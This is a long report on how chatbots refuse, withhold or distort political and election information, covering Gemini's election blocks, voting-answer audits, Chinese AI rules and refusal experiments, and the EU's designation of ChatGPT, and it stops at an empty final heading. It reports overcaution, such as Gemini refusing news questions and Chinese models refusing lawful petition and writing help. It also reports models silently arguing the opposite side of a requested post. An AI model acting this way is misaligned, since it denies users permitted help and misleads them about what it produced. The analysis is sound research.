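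None of the four models refused any request, so a count of open refusals would have given them all perfect scores. But when the researchers asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time, without telling the user. When asked for posts arguing "yes", the two models switched sides 11% and 13% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 switched sides far less often. An automatic classifier with 89% accuracy judged which side each text took, so the rates of a few per cent may be mostly noise. The 22% is harder to dismiss as classifier error, because the classifier put GPT-4o on the wrong side in only about 3% of direct "no" answers.

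Some of the switches matter little. When one prompt asked for a post against making safety a priority at public events, DeepSeek's model wrote in favour of safety. Other switches involved ordinary political disputes. When asked to argue against public funding for broadcasters, both GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model defended the funding on three of five questions. A user who read the post would notice the switch, but software that generates posts in bulk might publish it without anyone reading it.

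### Election questions at Google and Microsoft

Google restricted Gemini's answers on the whole subject of elections. It announced limits for the United States in December 2023, and in March 2024 it confirmed to TechCrunch that it was extending them worldwide. Gemini began answering questions about parties, candidates or politicians with a preset message. Firstpost's *Google bans Gemini AI from responding to election related queries* quotes a spokesperson saying that Google was acting "out of an abundance of caution" in a year of many elections.

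Chatbot companies had reason to be cautious about election questions. In January 2024 a group of more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions about voting to five leading models, including Gemini. According to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, all five failed to varying degrees. Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* reports that half of the responses were inaccurate. In one example from Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, no model correctly answered that Texas forbids voters to wear campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls. A voter who relied on answers like these could have lost time or even a vote, and a refusal with a link to the election office would have served that voter better.

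Google's block extended beyond questions of that kind. In July 2024 a reporter asked Gemini about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, and it replied that it could not help with "elections and political figures right now", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. The attempt was major news, and an answer about it could not have misled anyone about where to vote. The block also did not reliably protect users from false answers. In a 2024 audit, Democracy Reporting International found Gemini the least likely of the chatbots it tested to answer correctly, because it often either declined or made things up.

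AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, tested Copilot, Gemini and two GPT models on German state elections in 2024. It reports that its work made Microsoft's safeguards against election misinformation in Copilot substantially more reliable in German, which implies that they had worked poorly in that language before. Barriers to data access kept it from examining the other chatbots as closely.

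Google kept its restrictions on Gemini after the elections that had prompted them. AIChief's *Google Maintains Strict Limits on Gemini's Political Responses*, a summary of a TechCrunch test from March 2025, reports that Gemini still refused election questions and failed to identify political figures, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models more likely to answer.

### Do the restrictions still stand?

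Chatbots no longer withhold political information the way they did in 2024. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, were answering questions about elections by June 2026. Bernard found no updated election policy from Microsoft, but in an October 2026 audit, Copilot answered questions about how to vote.

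Ordinary Google search, which often shows an AI summary above the results, took longer to change. States United, an American group that works on elections, was collecting these summaries for its study *AI and Elections* when lists of links replaced many of them around 2 February 2026. The summaries had averaged about 225 words, while the new output had nine, followed by more links than before. In spot checks on the same days, other subjects still got written summaries. Before the change, 56% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election site, but none of the links-only responses did. States United asked Google's AI for the reason and received an answer about accuracy and advertising revenue, which is weak evidence of Google's motives.

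Bernard found that in June AI content was still missing from ordinary search results on elections. In September Google announced election tools for its AI summaries, AI Mode and the Gemini app, with data from state and local governments and the nonprofit Democracy Works. The announcement, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), does not mention the earlier restrictions or whether written summaries are back for every election question.

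Chatbots still tend to avoid telling people how to vote. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, a commercial vendor's test and a weaker source, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search products all declined to endorse a candidate or predict a winner. But McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, November 2026) reports that four of the five chatbots NPR tested listed people to vote for when pressed. Declining to choose for a voter is a small restriction if the chatbot will still describe the candidates.

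### Are the answers good enough to replace refusals?

The case for refusing questions about voting depends on how often the answers are wrong, and error rates vary widely across the audits of 2025 and 2026. States United found errors in 7 to 8% of answers from Google's AI and ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and in none of the 402 it collected in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that nearly 36% of answers about elections in a Forum AI study contained a factual error. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report on that study, gives error rates on voting questions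 of one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings.

The studies probably disagree in large part because they asked different questions. States United asked a fixed set of routine questions about three states, and its figure of zero does not cover missing information. Forum AI's study covered politics and world affairs as well as elections. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states with recent rule changes or disputes, where models were more likely to be out of date.

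That last audit, from June 2026, best shows what has replaced refusals. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions per state, in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on. They counted refusals as a separate category, which must have been almost empty in English because the other categories add up to nearly 100%. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 12% were wrong or outdated, including two from Meta's Muse Spark that gave the wrong date for Election Day. A further 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or a way of proving identity.

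By this measure, omissions were now much more common than refusals. They look more like poor research by the models than a policy of withholding, but voters still go without the information. Spanish speakers got worse answers, with only 55% accurate and complete. The models did better with false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions about rigged machines or votes by noncitizens, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time in English, and most answers refuted it. If the models had refused all such questions, users would not have seen those corrections. Most of these tests used the programming interface, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

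A referral is the better answer to some questions. A chatbot cannot name the right polling place without knowing the voter's address, and States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88% of its answers about polling places. It did so in only 34% of its answers to the other questions, even though state election offices also publish registration deadlines and candidate lists. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 89% of its answers.

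## What happens when the law tells providers which answers to withhold?

Chinese law tells providers what their models must not produce, whereas ChatGPT left candidates for governor off its lists without any law requiring it to. The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that companies or universities develop but don't offer to that public.

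Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national and personal virtues. The article also bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or interests, damages the national image, encourages separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and "false and harmful information".

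Only the last item on this long list, the rule against misinformation, depends on a statement being false, and the Measures do not define that term. A provider can therefore break the law with a true answer. For example, a chatbot that correctly reported that a Chinese minister had lied could damage the national image. Ordinary mistakes fall under a milder duty to take effective steps to make answers more accurate.

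Article 9 of the Measures makes the provider legally responsible as a producer of online content, so the provider cannot treat an answer as somebody else's speech. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the fault by retraining the model or by other means, and report to the authorities. A restriction added by retraining can also affect users abroad, to whom the Measures do not apply.

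Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains that providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file with the local internet regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest list, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 services filed by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps and functions had completed a simpler registration because they run on a model that someone else had already filed.

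### Two sets of test questions

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, quantifies how cautious a model has to be, which the Measures do not. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The T in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But its introduction describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation, so a provider that wants to file has good reason to follow it.

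An appendix lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern socialist values and closely follow the banned content in the Measures, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, personal rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services such as medical information. The suggested assessment includes three tests of the model's answers:

| Test | Questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
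| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Safety of answers in general | At least 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |

The standard requires one bank of questions that the model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer. The first covers the 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions on each. The second must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age, occupation and health. In a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model may answer at most 15 from the first and refuse at most 15 from the second. The standard lists the subjects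 but doesn't provide the questions.

A provider that blocked all questions about Chinese politics would fail the second test. The model has to discuss the country's political system and history without producing banned content, and it can do so safely by giving the official account or a vague answer. This may help explain why Alibaba's Qwen models moved from refusing political questions to answering them in the government's terms, although the study that found this shift did not test the explanation. The cap on refusals does not prevent omissions, because an incomplete answer still counts as an answer.

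Providers in China must also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. A foreign news site that often criticises the Party could fail that check. The standard recommends that providers keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and assessment and update it weekly. Providers must suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy text.

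On accuracy, the standard directs providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Mainstream perception is a poor guide to truth, especially in a country where the state controls much of what people read. A related draft on training data is more openly political. Its idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to the translators' summary in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

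It is uncertain how strictly regulators apply these requirements. CSET doubts that they can enforce the more demanding ones, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Some of these companies, including DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business, helped draft the requirements.

### New rules and enforcement in 2026

China had still not passed a dedicated AI law by September 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026). Rules for AI companions took effect in July, but they exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The 2023 Measures therefore still govern ordinary question-and-answer chatbots.

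In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on civil disputes over AI, including false output. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that a provider can be liable if it is notified that its system has generated content infringing someone's rights and fails to act promptly. A user who deliberately induces the system to produce such content can also be liable. These rules protect identifiable people after the content has been generated, whereas Article 4 requires providers to keep whole categories of content out of every answer.

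Regulators also ran a campaign against AI misuse from April 2026. Targets in the first phase included models that had not been filed with the authorities, weak filters and missing AI labels, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). By July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and removed nine open-source datasets. The makers of the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot later tightened their review of training data and answers, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The penalties the regulator publicised concerned impersonation, sexual content and harm to minors. The campaign's totals are therefore weak evidence about political answers, but the campaign does show that the authorities check whether providers have filed and whether their filters work.

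### What DeepSeek's answers left out

Qiu and colleagues audited DeepSeek-R1 after the Measures but before the current standard, comparing the model's printed reasoning with its answers. Answers that left out all of a topic's keywords were most common on the legal system, politics and history. About a quarter of the history topics led to an off-topic answer, an error or a blank, while none of the technology or environment topics did. They found that the off-topic answers came mostly on topics involving criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action.

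Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have written if nothing had intervened between its reasoning and its answer. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's base model, and compared the two models' answers. On 52 of the topics about specific events, V3 used the word "transparency" and R1 did not. On broader topics, R1 more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are frequent in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. The researchers suspect propaganda, but these words are common in writing about policy. V3 may also have its own restrictions, so its answers may differ from what an unrestricted model would have written.

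The audit's comparison with uncensored subjects is limited. It used 20 topics with no particular link to China, including the US Capitol riot and internet censorship in Iran. R1 kept the keywords for all 20, but if it dropped them on 11% of all topics regardless of subject, there would still be about a one in ten chance of finding no case among 20. The sample also had no harmless Chinese topics, so it is unclear whether R1 was reacting to sensitive subjects or to China.

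### Do Chinese models refuse more than others?

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared Chinese models with foreign ones. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the Chinese models refused politically sensitive requests substantially more often, especially on subjects that are sensitive in China.

A high refusal rate could also come from general caution. To check, Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese and four American models on 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between the two groups of models was 18 percentage points wider for the political requests. But 24% of all possible divisions of the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American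 models. Such comparisons depend a good deal on which models are included. In the Oversight Board's audit, DeepSeek's models refused requests for flyers about restrictive countries roughly as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did.

### Changing one thing at a time

The main experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. A user asks for help with something lawful and peaceful that concerns one of 18 policies, such as the minimum wage or rules on online speech. The researchers varied three features of the request:

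- The setting was a pair of Chinese cities, a pair of cities in a foreign democracy, or two invented towns.
- The user wanted help either to organise other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or to research and write alone.
- The user either supported or opposed the government's policy.

Within each topic, the requests for different settings differed only in the names of the places and the government. There were 216 political requests and 12 non-political ones, such as one about a book drive for a library. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

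| Political requests in English | Refusals, four Chinese models | Refusals, four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese cities | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Researching and writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

For the Chinese models, the country in which a request was set made by far the largest difference. Moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised refusals by 62 points. In one case, Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada, then refused to give the same help for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

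Refusals rose by 27 percentage points when a request asked for help organising people, and by 15 when it opposed the government. The models refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. A general tendency to refuse requests about organising does not explain this, because organising raised refusals of non-political requests by only eight points.

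The ordering resembles older findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Yet a 42% refusal rate is high for critics who are not trying to organise anyone. To check whether the models could tell criticism from mobilisation, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four models did so without refusing and recognised solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so they could draw the distinction but did not consistently act on it.

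Collateral censorship would explain this breadth. The result may not even serve the government well. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian rulers have tolerated some criticism because they learn from it about corrupt officials and failing policies, and a model that refuses to help critics leaves rulers with less of that information.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising stayed almost the same, but the gap between China and other settings shrank by 42 points, partly because deflections rose from 2% of answers to 23%. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap again, though not to its size in English. This part of the coding is preliminary, but it suggests that a count of open refusals misses much of what Chinese models withhold from people who write in Chinese.

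### Is Chinese law the cause?

The experiment shows that a model treats the same request differently when it concerns China, but it cannot show why. Chinese and American providers work under different laws, but they also differ in their training text, human raters and model design. Liu and colleagues name three explanations that fit their results: caution about unclear rules, a side effect of training against other harms, and the content of the training data.

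A purely legal explanation is harder to maintain because the American models also refused more often when a request concerned China (23% against zero) and when it involved organising people. The Interim Measures can hardly have caused that directly. Training data could have, since *State media control influences large language models* (Waight and colleagues, 2026) found that state-controlled media leads models to portray a country's leaders and institutions more favourably. That finding concerns what models say rather than what they refuse, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

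Law is still probably part of the cause for the Chinese models. The Measures ban content that threatens state power or social stability, the filing duty applies to services that can mobilise people, and the standard recommends testing whether a model refuses. A provider's own bank of test questions would provide much stronger evidence of the link, but none of these studies had one. Researchers could also compare versions of a model from before and after a rule change, or compare the version a company filed in China with the one it offers abroad.

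### Safety or politics?

Some political requests are dangerous, so a model may refuse them for safety. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish safety refusals from censorship by removing the political intent from prompts. They built 3,600 prompts, half from censored tweets and half from questions that are sensitive in China, which they adapted to several countries. They reduced each prompt to its topics and asked whether the model could answer questions about them. If a model still refused, they counted the refusal as censorship, because the new question asked for nothing harmful.

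Complete refusals fell from 37% to 7% for GPT-4o, from 39% to 5% for Qwen 2.5, and from 26% to 12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Meta's Llama. They fell from 63% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small American model, but the second figure is based on only 13% of its responses because the others were irrelevant or nonsensical.

The rewriting removes the harmful request along with the political intent, so a fall in refusals could come from either change. Yadav and colleagues also interpret their test in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, they take a fall in refusals as the sign of political censorship, but in the main analysis they take the remaining refusals as the sign.

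In a second test, the researchers left the prompts alone and erased the part of the model's internal signal that marks a text as political. Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 63% to 15%, and those by OLMo 7B, another small model, from 21% to 9%. This is better evidence that politics itself triggered many of Llama's refusals. But the same operation made a third model, LlamaGuard 3, stop working altogether, so damage to the models may explain some of the drop in refusals.

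Liu and colleagues changed only the names of places, which is a cleaner method but does not fully separate the motives either. Organising a petition is riskier in Wuhan than in Toronto, and a model that learned to protect its users might refuse more often for that reason. The law would then affect the model indirectly, by putting the user in danger. But concern for the user is a poor explanation for why the Chinese models also refused 24% of the requests from people who only wanted to research and write, alone, in support of the government.

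### What carries over to democracies

A democracy that made providers liable for false answers would also invite collateral censorship, and the vaguer the law, the more lawful questions providers would refuse. It is easy to train a chatbot to comply with a ban on giving the wrong date for an election, because anyone can look up the date. A ban on "harmful disinformation" would leave each provider to guess what a regulator might object to, much as Chinese providers must guess what damages the national image.

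China's standard includes a test of lawful questions that the model must answer, and democracies could add the same safeguard to a law that penalises wrong answers. A legislature would need to avoid two weaknesses in the Chinese version. It counts only refusals, so examiners would also have to check the answers for missing facts. Whoever picks the questions also decides which subjects the model must address, which is a reason to give that job to someone independent of the government.

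Much of the Chinese system is incompatible with Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty does not allow states to restrict speech to protect the national image, and "social stability" is too vague to tell people what they may say. In a democracy, providers could also challenge an order before an independent court, and users could try a competing chatbot. Switching helps less in China, where every public chatbot is subject to the same rules.

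The Chinese refusal rates therefore do not predict how often chatbots would refuse in a country with a narrow law on falsehood. They do not even measure the effect of China's own ban on false information, because none of these studies tested it separately. The researchers asked chatbots for comments, petitions and political writing, and most of those requests had no true or false answer. The Supreme People's Court's guidelines are a closer model for a narrow law, since they hold a provider responsible for a specific wrong to an identifiable person after it has been notified. A provider under that kind of rule has less reason to refuse a question in advance, but no audit has yet measured whether it refuses less.

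## Do the European Union's disinformation rules reach ChatGPT's answers?

The European Union's main law on online services, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires the largest companies to look for serious harm that their services could cause and reduce it, mostly by means they choose themselves. The EU has no list of forbidden answers like the one in China's Interim Measures. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, brought ChatGPT under the DSA's duties for the largest companies by designating it a very large online search engine (VLOSE), a search service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. No generative AI service had been in this tier before, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

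OpenAI will therefore have to treat misleading answers as a possible risk to elections or public health. It will not have to make every answer true, and the DSA does not let the Commission ban lawful falsehoods. But OpenAI may decide that the safest way to satisfy the Commission is to have ChatGPT answer fewer questions.

### What the designation covers

The designation is based on OpenAI's own figures. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, up from 120.4 million over the six months to September 2025. Both figures cover only the ChatGPT users who used search.

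In early December 2026, the strictest duties do not yet apply to ChatGPT, although the Digital Services Act's general rules for search engines already do. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the companies four months from notification to meet the new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". News reports disagree about the date. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, gives the end of December, while Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) gives the end of November, which would leave only three months.

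The European Commission's full press release does not specify whether the duties cover an answer that ChatGPT writes without searching. The Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that this "hybrid service" qualifies as a search engine. The release names ChatGPT as a whole and gives the Commission power to investigate "any related system".

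The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* relays a narrow reading from Politico, under which the DSA would cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, and note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. But they also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. The text of the decision might settle the question, but the Commission had not published it by 2 September, according to the media lawyer Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*.

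The narrow reading would be awkward to apply. ChatGPT searches the web automatically for some questions and not others, so one conversation can mix answers based on web pages with answers based only on training. If OpenAI retrained the model to be more careful about politicians in search answers, the change would probably affect the other answers too. A filter would be easier to confine to search answers.

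### Is a service that writes answers a search engine?

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format" containing the requested information.

Much of this fits ChatGPT when web search is on. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, and users can make it their browser's default search engine. Some publishers block it, but the words "in principle" allow for gaps, and Google does not index the whole web either. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, also supports this reading. According to Recital 119, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single answer could be an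 online search engine.

ChatGPT is harder to classify as an "intermediary". The DSA recognises three kinds: services that transmit data, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosting services that store what users provide. Mast points out that the drafters had in mind services that handle other people's content, so ordinary search engines were already a special case. ChatGPT also writes its own content. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues, whom Lorente and Gardhouse cite, argue that such a model cannot be a host because it, not the user, produces the text.

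Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT does store users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT that users create and share. That makes OpenAI a host of this material, but it does not make ChatGPT's answers user content. A better reply is that the definition of a search engine covers results in any format, and that Google and Bing now write summaries too. If composing an answer disqualified a service, a search engine could leave the DSA's strictest tier by replacing its links with prose.

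Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even without web access, because its training has stored much of the web's information in the model. This stretches the definition too far. A model that answers from its training may meet the same need as a search engine, but it does not search websites, unlike the chatbot described in Recital 119.

Mast considers the Commission's classification defensible and expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they have enough users. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for designation and noted in February that no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI. It also cited the December 2025 decision against X, in which the Commission looked at what a company does rather than its formal label.

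The Next Web suggests that the Commission avoided the alternative label, very large online platform, because it would have given OpenAI a liability shield. The DSA does shield hosts from liability, but for information that users provide, so the label probably would not have protected OpenAI from liability for ChatGPT's own sentences. A minister whom ChatGPT defamed could still sue OpenAI under national law, and the designation would not determine the outcome.

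Some AI answers came under the DSA before ChatGPT did. Google's AI summaries appear inside Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023, and Grok is built into X. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if the chatbot had been part of a social network, as Grok is. A provider's duties can therefore depend on which service the chatbot is built into, as well as on what the chatbot does.

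### From the law to an answer

The DSA has no rule for what ChatGPT should say when a user in Dublin asks, "Did the minister lie about the vaccine?" Instead, Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to affect those risks critically. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that could come from the service's design, operation or use. A tendency to give millions of people similar bad answers could be a systemic risk, but one bad answer is not.

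| Risks that Article 34 lists | How ChatGPT's answers could contribute |
|---|---|
| The spread of illegal content | Repeating a defamatory claim about the minister |
| Harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information | Describing ethnic groups in a biased way, or refusing lawful questions about the minister |
| Harm to civic discourse, elections or public security | Giving the wrong election date, or inventing a scandal before a vote |
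| Harm to public health, minors or well-being, and gender-based violence | Inventing side effects of the vaccine, or reinforcing a user's delusions |

Lorente and Gardhouse add that ChatGPT gives one fluent answer where a search engine gives several links, so users have less reason to compare sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should look at how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because the DSA lists harm to media pluralism as a risk. On that view, OpenAI would have to consider omissions as well as errors. If ChatGPT rarely cited the newspapers that had investigated the minister, its answers could add to a systemic risk even if every sentence in them were accurate.

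Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company finds. Its examples include changing a service's design, terms of use, moderation or algorithms. For the minister question, OpenAI could make ChatGPT search before answering, cite more varied sources or separate the medical facts from the accusation. It could also have ChatGPT decline to discuss whether named politicians are honest. The company chooses the measures, but it must give particular consideration to their effect on fundamental rights.

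An independent auditor checks each year whether the company has met its obligations. The company must later publish its risk assessment, its measures and the audit report, although it can remove confidential information. The first designated companies published theirs more than a year after their duties began, so OpenAI's first assessment may not be public before 2028. Outside researchers can also ask for data, and AlgorithmWatch is using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

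If the Commission thinks that a company's assessment or measures are inadequate, it can investigate and issue preliminary findings. The company can then examine the Commission's file and reply. A final decision against the company can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog puts the usual length of an investigation at 18 to 24 months, which is too long to correct a false answer during an election campaign.

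### Lawful falsehoods stay lawful

Article 3(h) of the DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks some other EU law or the law of a member state. A chatbot that denied the Holocaust to a user in Germany could produce illegal content because German criminal law forbids Holocaust denial. A false answer that a vaccine doesn't work would normally be lawful, and designation under the DSA does not change that. The DSA also rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store or transmit.

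Under Recital 84, companies assessing systemic risks should also consider legal information that contributes to them, including misleading content and disinformation. They should examine how their systems spread such content, but the recitals set no standard of truth for each result. The Science Media Center Germany therefore overstates the obligation when, in its introduction to Mast's statement, it describes a requirement that search results be free of disinformation.

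The DSA also lists freedom of expression and information among the things a service might harm, so unnecessary refusals are a risk in their own right. In principle, an auditor could criticise OpenAI for blocking all questions about ministers as well as for letting ChatGPT invent scandals about them. China's testing standard applies a cruder version of the same idea by capping refusals, but the DSA sets no numerical limit. An assessment that dealt carefully with false answers but gave refusals one vague paragraph would have an obvious gap, though a violation would be harder to prove.

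### How reducing risk could mean refusing more

The strongest pressure towards refusal comes from wrong answers being easier to document than the harm done by refusing. If ChatGPT gives a wrong election date, a journalist can take a screenshot, and a regulator can ask why OpenAI did not prevent the error. When ChatGPT declines to answer, the user may close the window, and it is hard to count the voters who never learn about a deadline as a result.

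Vague categories such as "negative effects on civic discourse" add to the pressure, much as vague bans do in China. Because OpenAI could be fined in proportion to its turnover, it might prefer a broad restriction that it can describe in a report. This would be close to collateral censorship, except that the company would fear being found to have handled a risk badly rather than being held liable for a particular unlawful statement.

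The European Commission's March 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that large services with generative AI base election information on reliable sources, such as election authorities, as far as possible, and warn users that answers may contain errors. This advice favours better answers over refusals, but it can still narrow the answers, because an election authority, though the best source for a polling date, is a poor source on an allegation that it miscounted votes.

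Google's worldwide block on election questions in Gemini shows how broadly a nervous provider might respond. The DSA was probably not the main cause, since the first limits Google announced were for the United States.

Risk assessment could also push providers toward fuller answers. If OpenAI found that ChatGPT's answers to European voters had gaps like those that de la Fuente and colleagues found in the United States, it would be sensible to improve retrieval and answer more fully. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger for ChatGPT, because the duties have not begun. Researchers could test this by asking it the same lawful questions before and after January 2027, in several EU languages and from both inside and outside the EU, and counting omissions as well as refusals.

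### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The EU also has a code specifically on disinformation. It began in 2018 as a voluntary Code of Practice, and companies and other organisations agreed a stronger version in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July 2025.

Its signatories choose which commitments to accept. These include cutting off advertising money from sites that spread disinformation, labelling political advertising, acting against fake accounts, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers data. Most of the commitments concern social networks and advertising, and none requires a chatbot to give a particular answer to a disputed question. A commitment on AI covers transparency and manipulative uses such as deepfakes.

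Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all provide chatbots, had signed the code for services such as Google Search, Bing and Facebook by the time it joined the DSA framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not signatories then, and X had left the earlier code in 2023. Signing is also weak evidence of what a company does in practice. Although one part of the code envisaged building in fact-checks, Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build them into its search results or YouTube's ranking.

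The code is still legally voluntary, but ignoring it has become riskier. For a designated service, following a code can count as reducing risk, and auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments. Under Recital 104 of the DSA, when the Commission judges whether a company broke the law, it may take into account the company's refusal to take part in a code without a proper explanation. OpenAI can therefore decline to sign if it explains why and deals with the risks in some other way.

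### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act has two sets of duties that bear on false answers. Under Article 50, a provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The same duty applies to people who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules concern where content came from and apply whether or not it is true, so a false answer with the right label complies with them.

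The other set applies to the most powerful foundation models. Their providers must test the models and assess and reduce systemic risks, a term that the AI Act defines separately from the DSA. According to The Next Web, expert guidance on these duties singles out nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Large-scale manipulation could include a disinformation campaign that used a model to persuade voters, but probably not a chatbot's accidental errors about the dates of a minister's speeches. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Politico that the guidance focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights.

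Mast suggests that the two laws could complement each other, with the AI Act covering the model and the DSA covering the service people use. Neither imposes a general duty to tell the truth. The closest EU equivalent is the General Data Protection Regulation's requirement that companies keep personal data accurate. The minister might use that rule against a false statement about themselves, but it would not help with a false statement about a vaccine.

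### Is this censorship by regulator?

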